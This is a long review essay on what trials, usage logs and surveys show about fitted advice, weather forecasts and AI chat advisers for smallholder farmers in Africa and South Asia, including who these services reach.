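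The main problem was that farmers used much less fertilizer than even the general advice recommended, which a more exact recommendation could not fix. Lack of cash seems to have been one obstacle, because after two years only households in the wealthier half of the sample used significantly more fertilizer. Risk may have been another, since farmers bought more when they could see what they would earn at a bad price as well as a good one. Two members of the team have since helped register a trial, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (2026), which tests whether an AI adviser can help 1,680 maize-growing households by explaining how uncertain the returns to fertilizer are.

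Oyinbo and colleagues did not subsidize fertilizer, but they cite a trial in Tanzania that did. In that trial, Harou and colleagues found that advice based on soil tests raised fertilizer use and maize yields only when farmers also got a subsidy. Fitted advice can work without extra cash when farmers use too much fertilizer. In Bangladesh, Islam and Beg gave rice farmers a chart for judging by leaf colour whether a crop needed more nitrogen. With simple training, these farmers cut their urea use and harvested no less.

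### Advice based on photographs

*Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, is the most direct comparison of fitted and general advice. It tested a service in 257 villages in India and Kenya over three seasons. In a random half of the villages, agronomists sent farmers advice based on smartphone photographs of their own fields. In the other half, farmers got standard advice for the crop's growth stage. Because people and not AI models wrote the fitted advice, model errors cannot explain the results.

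The researchers planned one message every 14 days for both groups, so that any difference between the groups would come from the messages' content and not their frequency. The standard messages were already slightly fitted to each farm, since the service timed them by the farmer's sowing date.

The fitted messages did no better than general ones. In the comparison group, 44% of farmers thought the advice suited their crop's needs, almost the same share as among farmers who got fitted messages. Those who got fitted messages knew no more about the topics covered, adopted no more of the recommended practices and had no higher yields. They hired slightly less labour and relied more on their families. Ceballos and colleagues suggest this was because taking photographs brought family members to the field more often, and they did some of the work while there.

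One likely reason for the null result is that many fitted messages contained nothing specific to the farm. In India, only about 2% dealt with a problem an agronomist saw in the farmer's photographs. Nearly half contained no advice, only a remark, such as that the crop was doing well. In Kenya, where a trained farmer in each village took the photographs for the others, about 61% of the messages dealt with a specific problem.

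The Kenyan villages are therefore the better test. Farmers there used almost the same number of recommended technologies whichever messages they got, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% either way. This is good evidence that fitting the messages did not change practices. The evidence about harvests is weaker, because the interval for yields runs from 19% lower to 12% higher and so does not exclude a gain as large as the 7% from RiceAdvice. The yield interval in India is narrower, from 6.5% lower to 2% higher, but farmers there received hardly any fitted advice, and fewer than half of those surveyed received any messages.

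RiceAdvice and the photograph service also differed in what they offered. An extension agent brought the RiceAdvice plan to the farm and could explain it, and the plan concerned a large expense that farmers had to decide on every season. The photograph service sent short texts, often to people whose crop had no visible problem. Only about 60% of the farmers who said they had received messages said they had understood them.

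### Does it matter more that farmers read the advice?

Ceballos and colleagues conclude that services should put more effort into getting farmers to engage with advice than into personalizing it. A lottery decided which villages got fitted messages, so the researchers could study personalization by itself. Engagement was harder to study because farmers chose whether to read the messages.

The researchers counted farmers as engaged if they said they had received messages and read at least a quarter of them. About half the farmers in each group met this standard. The researchers matched each engaged farmer with three who had not engaged but grew the same crop, were assigned the same kind of message and had a similar propensity score. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a farmer with given characteristics would engage with the messages.

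Engaged farmers had a better opinion of the advice, scored higher on a knowledge test and used more of the recommended technologies. In India, their knowledge scores were about 6% higher than those of matched farmers. These gaps were about the same size for fitted and general messages, which supports the finding that personalization added nothing, even for people who read the messages.

The evidence that engagement itself helped is much weaker, because farmers were not randomly assigned to read the advice. Those who read it may be more curious or ambitious, or may have known more before the messages began. Matching can remove differences that the survey recorded, such as schooling or land, but not unrecorded ones such as curiosity. Farmers also reported their own reading and farming practices, and some may have exaggerated both.

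In the same trial, Indian farmers who received more messages, fitted or general, were more likely to report crop damage, which shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The messages are unlikely to have damaged the crops. More likely, farmers who took part more actively also noticed or reported more damage, or had more of it to begin with. To learn whether engagement improves farming, researchers would have to randomize something that makes farmers pay more attention, such as recorded calls instead of texts.

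### Why two studies of RiceAdvice disagree

A study that used matching also estimated a much larger yield gain from RiceAdvice than the Kano trial did. Abioye, Fadare and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption impact and heterogeneity of mobile agricultural advisory technologies among smallholder farmers*, surveyed 795 rice farmers in Ebonyi State, Nigeria, and matched those who used the app with similar farmers who didn't. They estimate that the app raised yields by 1,907 kg per hectare. That is nearly eight times the gain from advice alone in Kano, and more than twice the gain there when farmers also got free fertilizer.

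Part of the difference could be real. Ebonyi is a different state, and its soils may respond differently. The matching study also estimates the effect on farmers who used the app, while a trial's average includes farmers who ignored the advice. But if ignored advice explained the whole difference, only about 13% of the farmers who received the app's advice in Kano could have acted on it, which is hard to believe because agents visited them several times a season.

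More likely, the farmers who used the app in Ebonyi would have had higher yields anyway. Abioye and colleagues found that training on the app, contact with extension agents, smartphone ownership and running a seed business all helped predict who used it. Researchers can match farmers on traits like these, but not on water supply or farming skill unless the survey measured them. If extension agents pick the most promising farmers for training, they choose partly on qualities that a survey misses. The training may also cover more than the app, in which case some of the estimated gain comes from the other lessons.

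Abioye and colleagues checked for hidden differences with a Rosenbaum bounds test. For two matched farmers, the test calculates how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to raise one farmer's odds of using the app before the result stopped being statistically significant. They report that the gain held up. However, the test can't show whether such a trait exists, and it checks whether the effect is above zero, not how large it is. If the true gain were 250 kg and better farmers were more likely to use the app, the estimate could be far too high and still pass.

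### When the same news is good for one farmer and bad for another

Most maize farmers in the Nigerian trial used too little fertilizer, so good advice for nearly all of them was to use more. The right response to a weather forecast, however, depends on what the farmer was expecting. In India, an early monsoon means a longer season and better harvests, especially for cotton. A monsoon that arrives three weeks late cuts cotton yields by 5% to 9% and rice yields by 2% to 3%. Farmers have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the rain will come.

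Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested a forecast of the monsoon's arrival in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, in 2022. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to a comparison group. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had produced the forecast about 40 days ahead. To learn when each farmer expected the monsoon, interviewers asked the farmer to spread ten beans across periods of about two weeks, putting more on the likelier periods.

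The forecast correctly predicted that the monsoon would arrive around its average date. Farmers in villages that received the forecast had expectations 26% closer to the actual date than farmers in the comparison villages. The researchers divided farmers into three equal groups by what they had expected before the forecast. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon got good news, and their index of farm investment rose by 0.31 standard deviations relative to similar farmers without the forecast. Farmers who had expected an average monsoon did not change their investment. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon got bad news, and their investment fell by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations. That fall could be due to chance, but the difference in response between farmers who had expected an early monsoon and those who had expected a late one is very unlikely to be.

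Farmers who got bad news from the forecast planted 22% less land, while those who got good news planted 21% more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Averaged over all three groups, the effect on the investment index was only about 0.08 standard deviations, so that average alone would make the forecast seem to have done little.

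The researchers had pre-registered a comparison of two groups of farmers, divided by their expectations. They used three groups instead because the forecast was a range of dates, and about 40% of farmers had already expected a date within that range. Other ways of dividing the farmers gave similar results.

Every farmer in the forecast group heard the same forecast. They fitted it to their own situation, without a tool that used data about their farms, by comparing it with what they had expected. General information may be enough when farmers already know the other facts that matter. An app such as RiceAdvice helps more when farmers can't easily work out the answer themselves, such as the right mix of fertilizers for a particular field.

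The effect on farmers' earnings is less clear. Floods in July damaged many fields, so extra planting did not reliably bring extra profit. Among farmers not affected by the floods, harvests and profits changed in the same direction as planting, but the estimates are imprecise. Lower farm profit among farmers who got bad news does not mean the forecast hurt them, since some appear to have put more effort into businesses outside farming. Across all farmers, food consumption per person rose by 7% and a welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant.

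The trial also covered only one year, in which the forecast was right. In tests on past data, the forecast was right in 73% of years. If a correct forecast brings a gain and a wrong one brings a loss, farmers benefit on average as long as the loss is less than 2.7 times the gain (0.73 ÷ 0.27). That seems likely, but the trial can't show what happens when farmers plant more land and the rain comes late.

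The effect of insurance depended on when farmers expected the monsoon. Insured farmers who had expected an early or average monsoon invested more, while those who had expected a late one did not change their investment. Insurance therefore encouraged extra investment by the farmers whom the forecast would have warned.

### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

The Indian government has since sent forecasts to far more farmers, and J-PAL reports that the Telangana findings helped inform its decisions. In an early round, the agriculture ministry texted 9.45 million farmers, including 0.85 million in Telangana who got monsoon forecasts developed by a Potsdam researcher, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. In 2025 the ministry used AI weather models instead and texted monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13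 states, up to four weeks before the rain, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*.

The 2025 forecasts seem to have been accurate in a difficult year. The monsoon stopped advancing for several weeks, and the forecasts captured the pause, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). There is less evidence that farmers acted on them. In phone surveys after the earlier round, 90% of farmers said the information was useful for planting decisions, which is encouraging but doesn't show what they would have planted without it. In *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, Google credits the 2025 forecasts with helping farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops.

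Nobody appears to have published a comparison between farmers who got the 2025 texts and similar farmers who did not, so the texts' effect on planting, harvests and incomes is unknown. The Telangana result may not apply to the texts, because interviewers there delivered the forecast in person with a sheet showing its past accuracy, and a research organization that farmers knew and trusted backed it. A text message is easier to ignore, and the pause in 2025 may have called for different decisions from the ones farmers made in an average year. The ministry could measure the effect by randomly choosing which villages get the texts first in a future season.

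## What have AI chat advisers for farmers been shown to do?

RiceAdvice and the monsoon forecast each dealt with one kind of decision, which the designers had chosen. With an AI adviser, farmers choose what to ask about, such as a sick cow or the price of beans. Logs and surveys show that many farmers use these tools and like them. It is still unknown whether the tools raise harvests or incomes, because no completed randomized trial of an AI adviser for farmers appears to have measured either.

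### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how these tools worked in five pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar from 2023 to 2025. The Gates Foundation gave the programme $4 million, and GIZ, the German government's development agency, managed it. Four teams received funding and a fifth joined at its own cost. Farmer.Chat (now often written FarmerChat) was one of the five tools. Another, from the phone-information company Viamo, works on basic phones with no internet. A Kenyan farmer calls a number, and the system hangs up and calls her back to save her airtime.

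*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the technology, follows one question through such a system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rain, calls and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

1. A speech-recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
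3. Another program classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside service.
4. The system searches a library of vetted farming documents, such as manuals from research institutes and ministries, for advice on when to plant beans in Kenya.
5. A large language model writes an answer from those passages and the forecast.
6. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech model reads it aloud.

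The farmer hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking. Developers call steps 4 and 5 retrieval-augmented generation.

*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat adviser whose developers cut the source documents into passages and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the farmer's question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it. It then ranks them by relevance and gives the best ones to the language model. The system translates everything into English because the answers were worse when the team let the model answer directly in the farmer's language. Newer models can reason in Swahili or Hindi, and some take speech directly, so developers may be able to drop several of these steps.

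Each step takes time. Farmer.Chat took nine seconds on average to reply in 2024, and spent about a third of that ranking passages. One pilot team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from about four minutes to just under ten seconds, by using computers in the same country and sending smaller audio files.

### Where errors enter

A mistake at one step usually carries through to the next. If speech recognition, translation, retrieval and writing were each correct 95% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, only about 81% of questions (0.95⁴) would get through all four steps without a mistake.

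Collis and colleagues describe some mistakes that would be hard to foresee. Speech software may transcribe a Hindi speaker's pronunciation of "mushroom" as the Hindi word for mosquitoes, and the system then searches for advice about mosquitoes. Hindi speakers spell their word for paddy rice in more than one way, and two of the best translation models translated some of the spellings as "money".

Less widely used languages are harder still. Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of recordings from more than 500 farmers who speak Gikuyu, a major Kenyan language, and used them to train what was then the best Gikuyu speech-recognition model. Even so, the results were poor when they fed its output into a translation model, probably because different models write the accent marks over *i* and *u* differently. Gikuyu speakers can cope with either version, but the translation models produced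 very different English depending on which marks they received.

Retrieval can return irrelevant material too. In a check of more than 1,000 Farmer.Chat questions, an average of 71% of the retrieved material was relevant. The language model may also add claims that the documents do not support. Preparing the document library takes a lot of work. Each pilot team had qualified staff read dozens of documents, sometimes more than 100, to remove wrong or outdated advice. Most good material was in English, and the teams often repeated one another's work.

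Better software will not easily make up for missing facts about the farm. The right answer may depend on what the farmer grew last season, how much fertilizer she has already applied and what she can afford. An AI adviser has these facts only if she provides them, either unprompted or in reply to its questions. Its advantage over a push message depends on this exchange, but many farmers ask short questions that leave out most of the details. One user's whole question was "Coffee spraying".

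### How accurate are the answers?

Accuracy tests can show whether a tool gives good advice, but not whether anyone follows it. For the pilots, agronomists wrote reference answers to 114 questions, some drawn from nearly 29,000 that users had asked. They graded several language models' answers for correctness, completeness and clarity, among other things. All the models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

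A stricter test from Digital Green gave a worse result. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, started with almost 12,000 farming questions from Bihar and expert-corrected answers. They split each answer into separate facts, about nine per answer, such as one dose of urea and the day to apply it. They then counted how many of these facts a model gave when answering questions it had not seen in training.

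Answers from GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, included 26% of the facts, or between two and three out of nine. After the team trained it further on the experts' answers, it included 50%, but the share of its statements that matched the experts' list fell from 64% to 53%. A statement missing from the list is not necessarily wrong, but it may be padding or an error. The best model in the test, a larger one with more training data, included 59%.

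The two tests probably give different results because they penalize different faults. An agronomist reading an answer will notice a wrong dose more easily than a missing one. Advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately" would lose few marks for correctness because it contains no error, but a farmer can't do much with it, and counting the facts in it would show how vague it is.

Outright contradictions of expert advice were rarer. On 200 questions about pesticides, the original model contradicted the experts in about six answers. The retrained model, with a second model rewriting its output, did so in about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each version gave doses more than double the recommended amount at most twice. Agronomists who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred the retrained model's in 203 of 308 cases. They could not declare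 a tie, so some of those preferences may have been slight.

Digital Green designed this test of the kind of product it makes. The test used written questions, so it missed any errors in speech recognition. It also used old models. Today's best models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but general-knowledge tests can't show by how much, because many of the facts in this test concern planting dates and approved products in Bihar.

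Developers also use automatic scores, which are easier to misread. In 2024 nearly 80% of Farmer.Chat's answers scored high on "faithfulness", meaning that another language model judged them to agree with the passages the software had retrieved. An answer can score high even if the retrieved passage is about the wrong disease.

### What do usage logs show?

Chat advisers' logs record what people asked and whether they came back. Farmer.Chat started in Kenya in October 2023, and Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that 8,805 users there had sent it 225,500 questions. The users included government extension agents and farmers who each pass on advice to 15 to 30 neighbours, as well as ordinary farmers. Nearly half the questions were about dairy cows or chickens, which few of the push-message services in earlier trials covered.

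The tool answered about 75% of the questions. Two-thirds of the rest were farming questions that its documents had too little information to answer. Refusing to answer may be better than guessing, but a farmer who gets no answer may not ask again.

About 35% of users sent nearly 80% of the questions, roughly 59 each, compared with 8 each for everyone else. Use of the Gujarat hotline was even more concentrated. The question count overstates how much users asked on their own, because in February 2024 the developers added suggested follow-up questions that users could tap. At busy times, these made up more than 45% of all interactions.

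The number of users has grown quickly since. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* quotes a Digital Green director who says more than a million farmers use the app, but that figure doesn't measure the app's effect on farming.

### What do farmers report?

Surveys also collect users' own accounts of what they did. 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 farmers who had used the five pilot tools. The average net promoter score was 60, compared with benchmarks of 26 for digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. The score is the percentage of people who rate their willingness to recommend a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. The sample was unusual in that 30% of the farmers had a university degree, polytechnic qualification or similar. Even so, 33% found the information hard to understand. Among those who had not applied the advice, half said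 it was because they lacked money or the recommended inputs.

60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* summarizes a survey of 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat that used a better method than most. Interviewers had each farmer's last three questions from the app's records, but not the answers. They asked farmers whether they remembered the questions and what they had done about them. The firm then compared the reported actions with the recorded advice. Of the farmers surveyed, 66% said they had acted on an answer, and 80% of those described something that at least partly matched the advice. So about half of all the farmers surveyed gave an account consistent with following the app's advice at least in part.

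This check makes it harder for a farmer to please the interviewer by vaguely claiming to have followed the advice. But it can't show that the app caused the action. A farmer who asks how to treat armyworm is already worried about it and might have sprayed anyway, on the advice of a neighbour or a shopkeeper. To find out, researchers would have to ask farmers without the app what they did about the same problem.

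In the same survey, 99% of farmers called the recommendations trustworthy. But early observations from user tests by Digital Green and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reported by Rural 21, suggest that farmers trust the advice more when it agrees with their own experience and with what other advisers have told them. Such advice may be correct without changing what farmers do.

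### A voice line in Nigeria

Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company that arranges loans and farm supplies for smallholders, opened an AI voice line in July 2024. Farmers can call it free from any phone and ask questions in Yoruba, Hausa or English, and the company has since added two more languages. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) reports that more than 12,000 farmers have used the line and that the average call lasts 18 minutes. GSMA is the trade body for mobile operators and runs the fund that supported the company. It interprets the long calls as a sign of interest, although some callers may need that long to get a usable answer.

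When GSMA surveyed the company's users, 84% of whom were men, the line had been open for only about a week. Some farmers said it couldn't answer questions about their crops, or about money and running the farm. Others liked being able to call at any hour without waiting for an agent. Some older farmers preferred to talk to somebody in person, and users said people took the AI for a white person and therefore an outsider. Most users of the company's earlier advice, which came by text message and through agents, had found it too complicated. A voice line may help because callers can ask for an explanation.

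Crop2Cash also cites farmers who report a 70% rise in income. The company provides credit, seed and fertilizer as well as advice, and the figure has no comparison group, so the rise can't be attributed to the AI line.

Farmers may value digital advice more for selling than for growing, according to IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), a post that features Crop2Cash. This would fit the complaint that the new line could not help with money and management, as well as the trials in Malawi and Guinea-Bissau, where farmers sold more without a measured gain in yield. But farmers can value help with selling without selling more, so a trial would have to record sales as well as yields to measure the benefit.

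### Comparing the same farmers before and after

*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving farmers the same information. The researchers put soil sensors in a commercial sugarcane field and a university vegetable plot in Punjab, Pakistan. For the first 15 days, they only watched how the managers and workers did their jobs. For the next 15 days, the managers and workers could see the sensor readings on an online dashboard in Urdu. For the last 15 days, they had a WhatsApp chatbot that turned the readings into advice by text or voice note.

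People hardly used the dashboard, and one worker never opened it, but they used the chatbot almost every day. After the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough, the sugarcane manager postponed irrigation. The study is useful evidence that people with little schooling may prefer a conversation to a chart, but it involved only five people, one of whom left midway for health reasons, and it did not try to measure yields.

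The design also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of its timing. The chatbot always came last, when people had already spent a month with the researchers and the sensors. By then the crops were at a later stage, and the soil on the vegetable plot had become very acidic, which gave the workers more to ask about. The chatbot could also send alerts and daily summaries unasked, whereas somebody had to remember to open the dashboard. Using more plots and randomizing which tool came first on each could have ruled out some of these explanations.

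The vegetable plot also shows why a farmer's approval is weak evidence that advice is accurate. The chatbot warned that the soil was too acidic and suggested correcting it with lime or neem oil. Lime makes soil less acidic, but neem oil is a pest treatment and does not. The worker could not afford the treatment but called the advice "solid and correct". In a separate test on 99 artificial questions, four AI models judged more than 90% of the chatbot's answers correct, but no agronomist checked the answers.

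The large yield gains reported for Virtual Agronomist users also come from a comparison without random assignment and rely on farmers' own reports.

### The randomized trials under way

Two large trials of Farmer.Chat should provide better evidence. The Kenyan trial, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, takes place in Nakuru County. Staff help farmers in the chosen villages install the app and show them how to phrase questions. Farmers in some villages also watch a short video of a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions and get them to consider new methods. The Ethiopian trial, registered with the American Economic Association as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), works through government extension agents in the Oromia region.

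| | Nakuru, Kenya | Oromia, Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 villages, about 3,000 farmers | 317 villages, about 2,600 farmers and 317 extension agents |
| Groups, by village | App; video; both; neither (150 each) | Agents trained on the app; agents trained and urged to sign up farmers; neither (105 or 106 each) |
| Main outcomes | Use of extension, knowledge, adoption, say over decisions | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, adoption, productivity |
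| Yield and income | Secondary outcomes | Productivity is a main outcome, and the sample size is partly based on farm revenue |
| Farmers have the app | November 2025 to December 2026 | June 2026 to December 2027 |
| Trial ends | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Neither trial appears to have published early results. The Ethiopian trial can show whether an AI adviser works better when an extension agent uses it or when farmers use it on their own phones, because some villages get only the trained agents. This matters where few farmers own smartphones. The lead researchers work at IFPRI and at universities in Bordeaux and Chicago, not at Digital Green, although IFPRI is a long-standing partner of Digital Green.

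Both trials are better placed to detect changes in practice than changes in income. The Kenyan registration gives no smallest detectable effect, but the assumptions used earlier, a standard deviation of half the mean yield and an intracluster correlation of 0.07, allow a rough estimate. The comparison is between 300 villages with the app and 300 without, at five farmers per village. After the correction for villages, the 1,500 farmers on each side carry about as much information as 1,170 unrelated ones:

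smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 1,170) × 50% ≈ 6% of mean yield

This assumes that the video does not change the effect of the app. A 6% average gain is close to what RiceAdvice achieved in Kano with repeated visits from agents, and more than three times the 1.7% from voice messages in Odisha. If only half the farmers used the app, the gain among users would have to average about 12%.

The Ethiopian trial's registration lists 21% as the smallest effect on yearly farm revenue that the trial can reliably detect. If the app raised revenue by 4%, the trial would have only about an 8% chance of detecting it. For fertilizer use, which 45% of farmers already report, the registration lists 3.5 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations. Those two figures don't match for a yes-or-no question, because 0.17 standard deviations would be about 8.5 points. The 3.5-point figure could be right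 if the researchers measure something else, such as the share of land that farmers fertilize. Otherwise the trial is less sensitive than that figure suggests.

So even if either trial finds no statistically significant effect on income, the true gain could still be as large as the gain from push messages. Pooling the two trials would make a gain of that size slightly easier to detect.

Other trials cover different uses of the technology. The Nigerian trial by Chamberlin and colleagues concerns the risks of buying fertilizer. A pilot described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* randomizes agripreneurs, local entrepreneurs who sell inputs and services to farmers. One group carries on as usual. In the other, the agripreneurs and their farmers get an AI tool that gives advice and helps them coordinate, for instance by showing the agripreneur which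 inputs farmers want. The researchers plan a larger trial with a third group, labelled "AI advisory". If that group gets the advice without the coordination, the trial could show whether the advice or the coordination matters, which the Malawi trial of messages and group selling could not.

All of these trials will measure a tool that keeps changing. Collis and colleagues report that one of the five pilot teams replaced its language model twice during the programme, and Digital Green can improve Farmer.Chat while the trials are running. The Nakuru results will describe the app as it was in 2026, and farmers may be using a more accurate version by the time researchers publish them.

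## Which farmers are reached, and can bad advice harm them?

The trials in Nakuru and Oromia will estimate an AI adviser's average effect on farmers, but average outcomes can improve while poorer farmers gain nothing. Some never get the service, and others understand the advice but cannot afford to follow it. A few may follow it and end up poorer than they would have been without it. Surveys of phone ownership can show who is left out, but a comparison group is needed to show that advice caused a loss.

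### Who has a phone that can run an adviser?

Women in low- and middle-income countries are 7% less likely than men to own a mobile phone and 12% less likely to use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*. The gaps are wider in the two regions where most trials of farming advice have taken place.

| Region, 2025 | Women who own a phone | Women who use mobile internet | How much less likely than men to use it |
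|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 84% | 65% | 12% |
| South Asia | 76% | 51% | 25% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 35% | 26% |

A recorded call can reach anyone with a phone, but a chat app needs the internet. In sub-Saharan Africa, a service that moved from calls to an app would lose about half of the women it could reach and two-fifths of the men. The share of African women online has grown from 23% to 35% since 2017, but because the population also grew, the number of women offline rose from 211 million to 226 million.

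These figures cover all adults, and farmers have less access than average. The gap between women and men in mobile internet use is usually two to three times wider in the countryside than in towns, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The main obstacles are the price of a handset and a lack of literacy and digital skills. People who are offline are more likely to be poor and to have little education, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025 Overview Report* (2025). Some AI advisers run on WhatsApp, and in India women are 38% less likely than men to use internet messaging, or 50% less likely in rural areas, according to ICTworks, a blog on technology in aid work.

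Voice lines that work on any phone can reach farmers who can't read or afford a smartphone, but only if the software handles their language well. They may still miss women, since 84% of respondents in the Nigerian survey of Crop2Cash's customers were men.

Human advisers leave out even more people. Pethe cites research in which government officers were 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than farmers with less than a hectare. In Uganda, only 16% of extension agents are women. So a phone service can narrow the gap in access to advice left by extension, even if it reaches poor farmers and women less often than others.

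### One phone in the household

A farmer whose household has a phone may not use it. Field staff in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, found that many families shared one smartphone, and that schoolchildren operated it because older farmers could not. Women often had to ask a male relative to show them the advice.

Services that send advice to the head of the household assume that he passes it on. Lecoutere, Spielman and Van Campenhout (2023), in *Empowering women through targeting information or role models*, tested this with 3,330 maize-growing couples in eastern Uganda. Staff visited each home with a tablet, once before planting and again around planting time, to show a ten-minute video about growing maize. The researchers chose at random whether the husband, the wife or both watched it. After the harvest, interviewers questioned husband and wife separately.

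The video recommended a new plant spacing that few farmers knew. When only the husband watched, about 26% of husbands and 13% of wives later picked the right spacing in a multiple-choice question. When only the wife watched, 19% of wives and 14% of husbands did. Husbands and wives who missed the video did about equally well, so couples seem to have shared little of what they learned. Wives also gained less from watching than husbands did (6 percentage points versus 12).

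Wives who watched the video alone made more of the farming decisions, adopted more of the recommended practices and had higher yields on the fields they managed. When couples watched together, they adopted more practices jointly, and husbands made fewer decisions alone. The gender of the farmer in the video mattered less. Its clearest effect was that husbands made fewer decisions alone when a man and a woman presented the advice together.

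The yield result is harder to interpret than the knowledge result. Lecoutere and her co-authors counted a field as the wife's if she said she alone had made at least three of five decisions about it. Because the video led wives to make more decisions, it also changed which fields counted as theirs. If some of the better fields moved into that group, its average yield would rise without any field producing more. The measures of decisions and adoption also rely on the wives' own reports.

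Farmers who have access to advice don't always seek it out, either. *Information and Communication Technologies to Provide Agricultural Advice to Smallholder Farmers* (Van Campenhout, Spielman and Lecoutere) reports on another part of the same experiment, in which 2,414 households also got a flyer with a free number for recorded advice. Fewer than 10% called, while the video reached nearly everyone because somebody brought it to their homes.

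In India, women, poorer farmers and less educated farmers often use phone advice less than others after they register, according to Precision Development's records from five states (Harigaya and Zhu 2025, *Customized Agricultural Advisory Services for Smallholder Farmers in India*). But in survey data from the Odisha trial, these groups benefited substantially from having the service. Harigaya and Zhu both work for Precision Development, which has an interest in the answer. Still, in the sugarcane trial in Kenya, farmers with no training gained the most, perhaps because they had the most to learn.

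### Knowing the remedy and not being able to use it

Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who cannot afford the spray her maize needs. Farmers in several trials were in a similar position. In Nigeria, only the wealthier half of households bought significantly more fertilizer after receiving advice, and in Tanzania, soil-test advice worked only with a subsidy.

Van Campenhout and his co-authors compared households that saw the Ugandan video with 256 that saw an unrelated one. The share of households where at least one spouse knew the new spacing rose by 13 percentage points, but the share using it rose by only 6, even though the spacing needs no purchase. It may take more care at planting, however. More households used urea and organic fertilizer but, as in the Nepal trial, no more of them used the fertilizers that farmers apply at planting.

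Yields were 10.5% higher among households that saw the video, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. These households grew the same amount of maize on less land, probably because the video advised farmers to try the new methods on a small area first and reinvest the profit. That is sensible advice for farmers with little money, since it limits their loss if the new methods fail.

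Women farmers often have fewer resources than their husbands. In Uganda, plots managed by men are 17.5% more productive than those managed by women, and researchers attribute the gap partly to unequal access to seed, fertilizer and labour. Married women also get less credit. Advice does not directly provide any of these resources. IFPRI's review *Do digital agricultural tools improve women's agency and well-being?* found that women gain most when a service is affordable and comes with access to resources.

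### An agent, an app or both?

An agent who visits the farm can bring advice to people without a smartphone and help them carry it out. *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (Mishra, Suresh and Bhatt, 2026) compared three ways of delivering the same soil-protection advice in a study of 1,760 households in 160 villages of Uttar Pradesh. ("Phygital" means physical plus digital.) In 40 villages, trained agents presented the digital advice and gave demonstrations. In another 40, farmers used an app themselves. A third group of 40 got both, and the last 40 got neither. Interviewers surveyed the households in 2023 and 2025.

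All three groups adopted more practices than the comparison villages. The app alone and the combination did better than the agents alone, and Mishra and her co-authors rank the combination first. In those two groups, the share of households with drainage ditches rose 40 to 49 percentage points more than in the comparison villages, and the share rotating crops rose 6 to 9 points more. Practices that most farmers already followed, such as spreading manure, hardly changed. Farmers learned about green manuring (growing a crop to plough into the soil), but few took it up, probably because of the labour.

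The 40-point rise in ditch digging is hard to believe. At the start, no more than 45% of households in any group owned a smartphone. If the app worked only through those households, nearly nine in ten of them would have had to dig ditches because of it. Some neighbours may have copied them, and more families may have bought smartphones by 2025. But adoption was self-reported, and farmers who had spent two years hearing about ditches may have wanted to please the interviewers. One member of the team supervised both the service and the data collection. By comparison, the texts about lime in Kenya and Rwanda changed the behaviour of about 2 farmers in 100.

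The article also contradicts itself. Its abstract lists drainage ditches among the practices that showed little additional improvement, and credits others, such as tree belts and intercropping. But the team added the credited practices only in the second survey, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

The article also doesn't settle whether farmers without smartphones do better with an agent. An earlier conference abstract on the same trial, *Enhancing climate-resilient farming through digital advisory services* (2025), reports the opposite ranking, with the highest adoption in the agent group, especially among women. The abstract gives no figures, and the article has no results by gender. The rankings may differ because the article compares changes over time between groups, while the abstract relies partly on comparing farmers who had phones and saw the content with those who did not.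 The plan in the AEA RCT Registry lists crop yields among the main outcomes, but the article reports none. This trial comes closest to testing agents against self-service, but it is weak evidence for either.

### How correct advice can cost a farmer money

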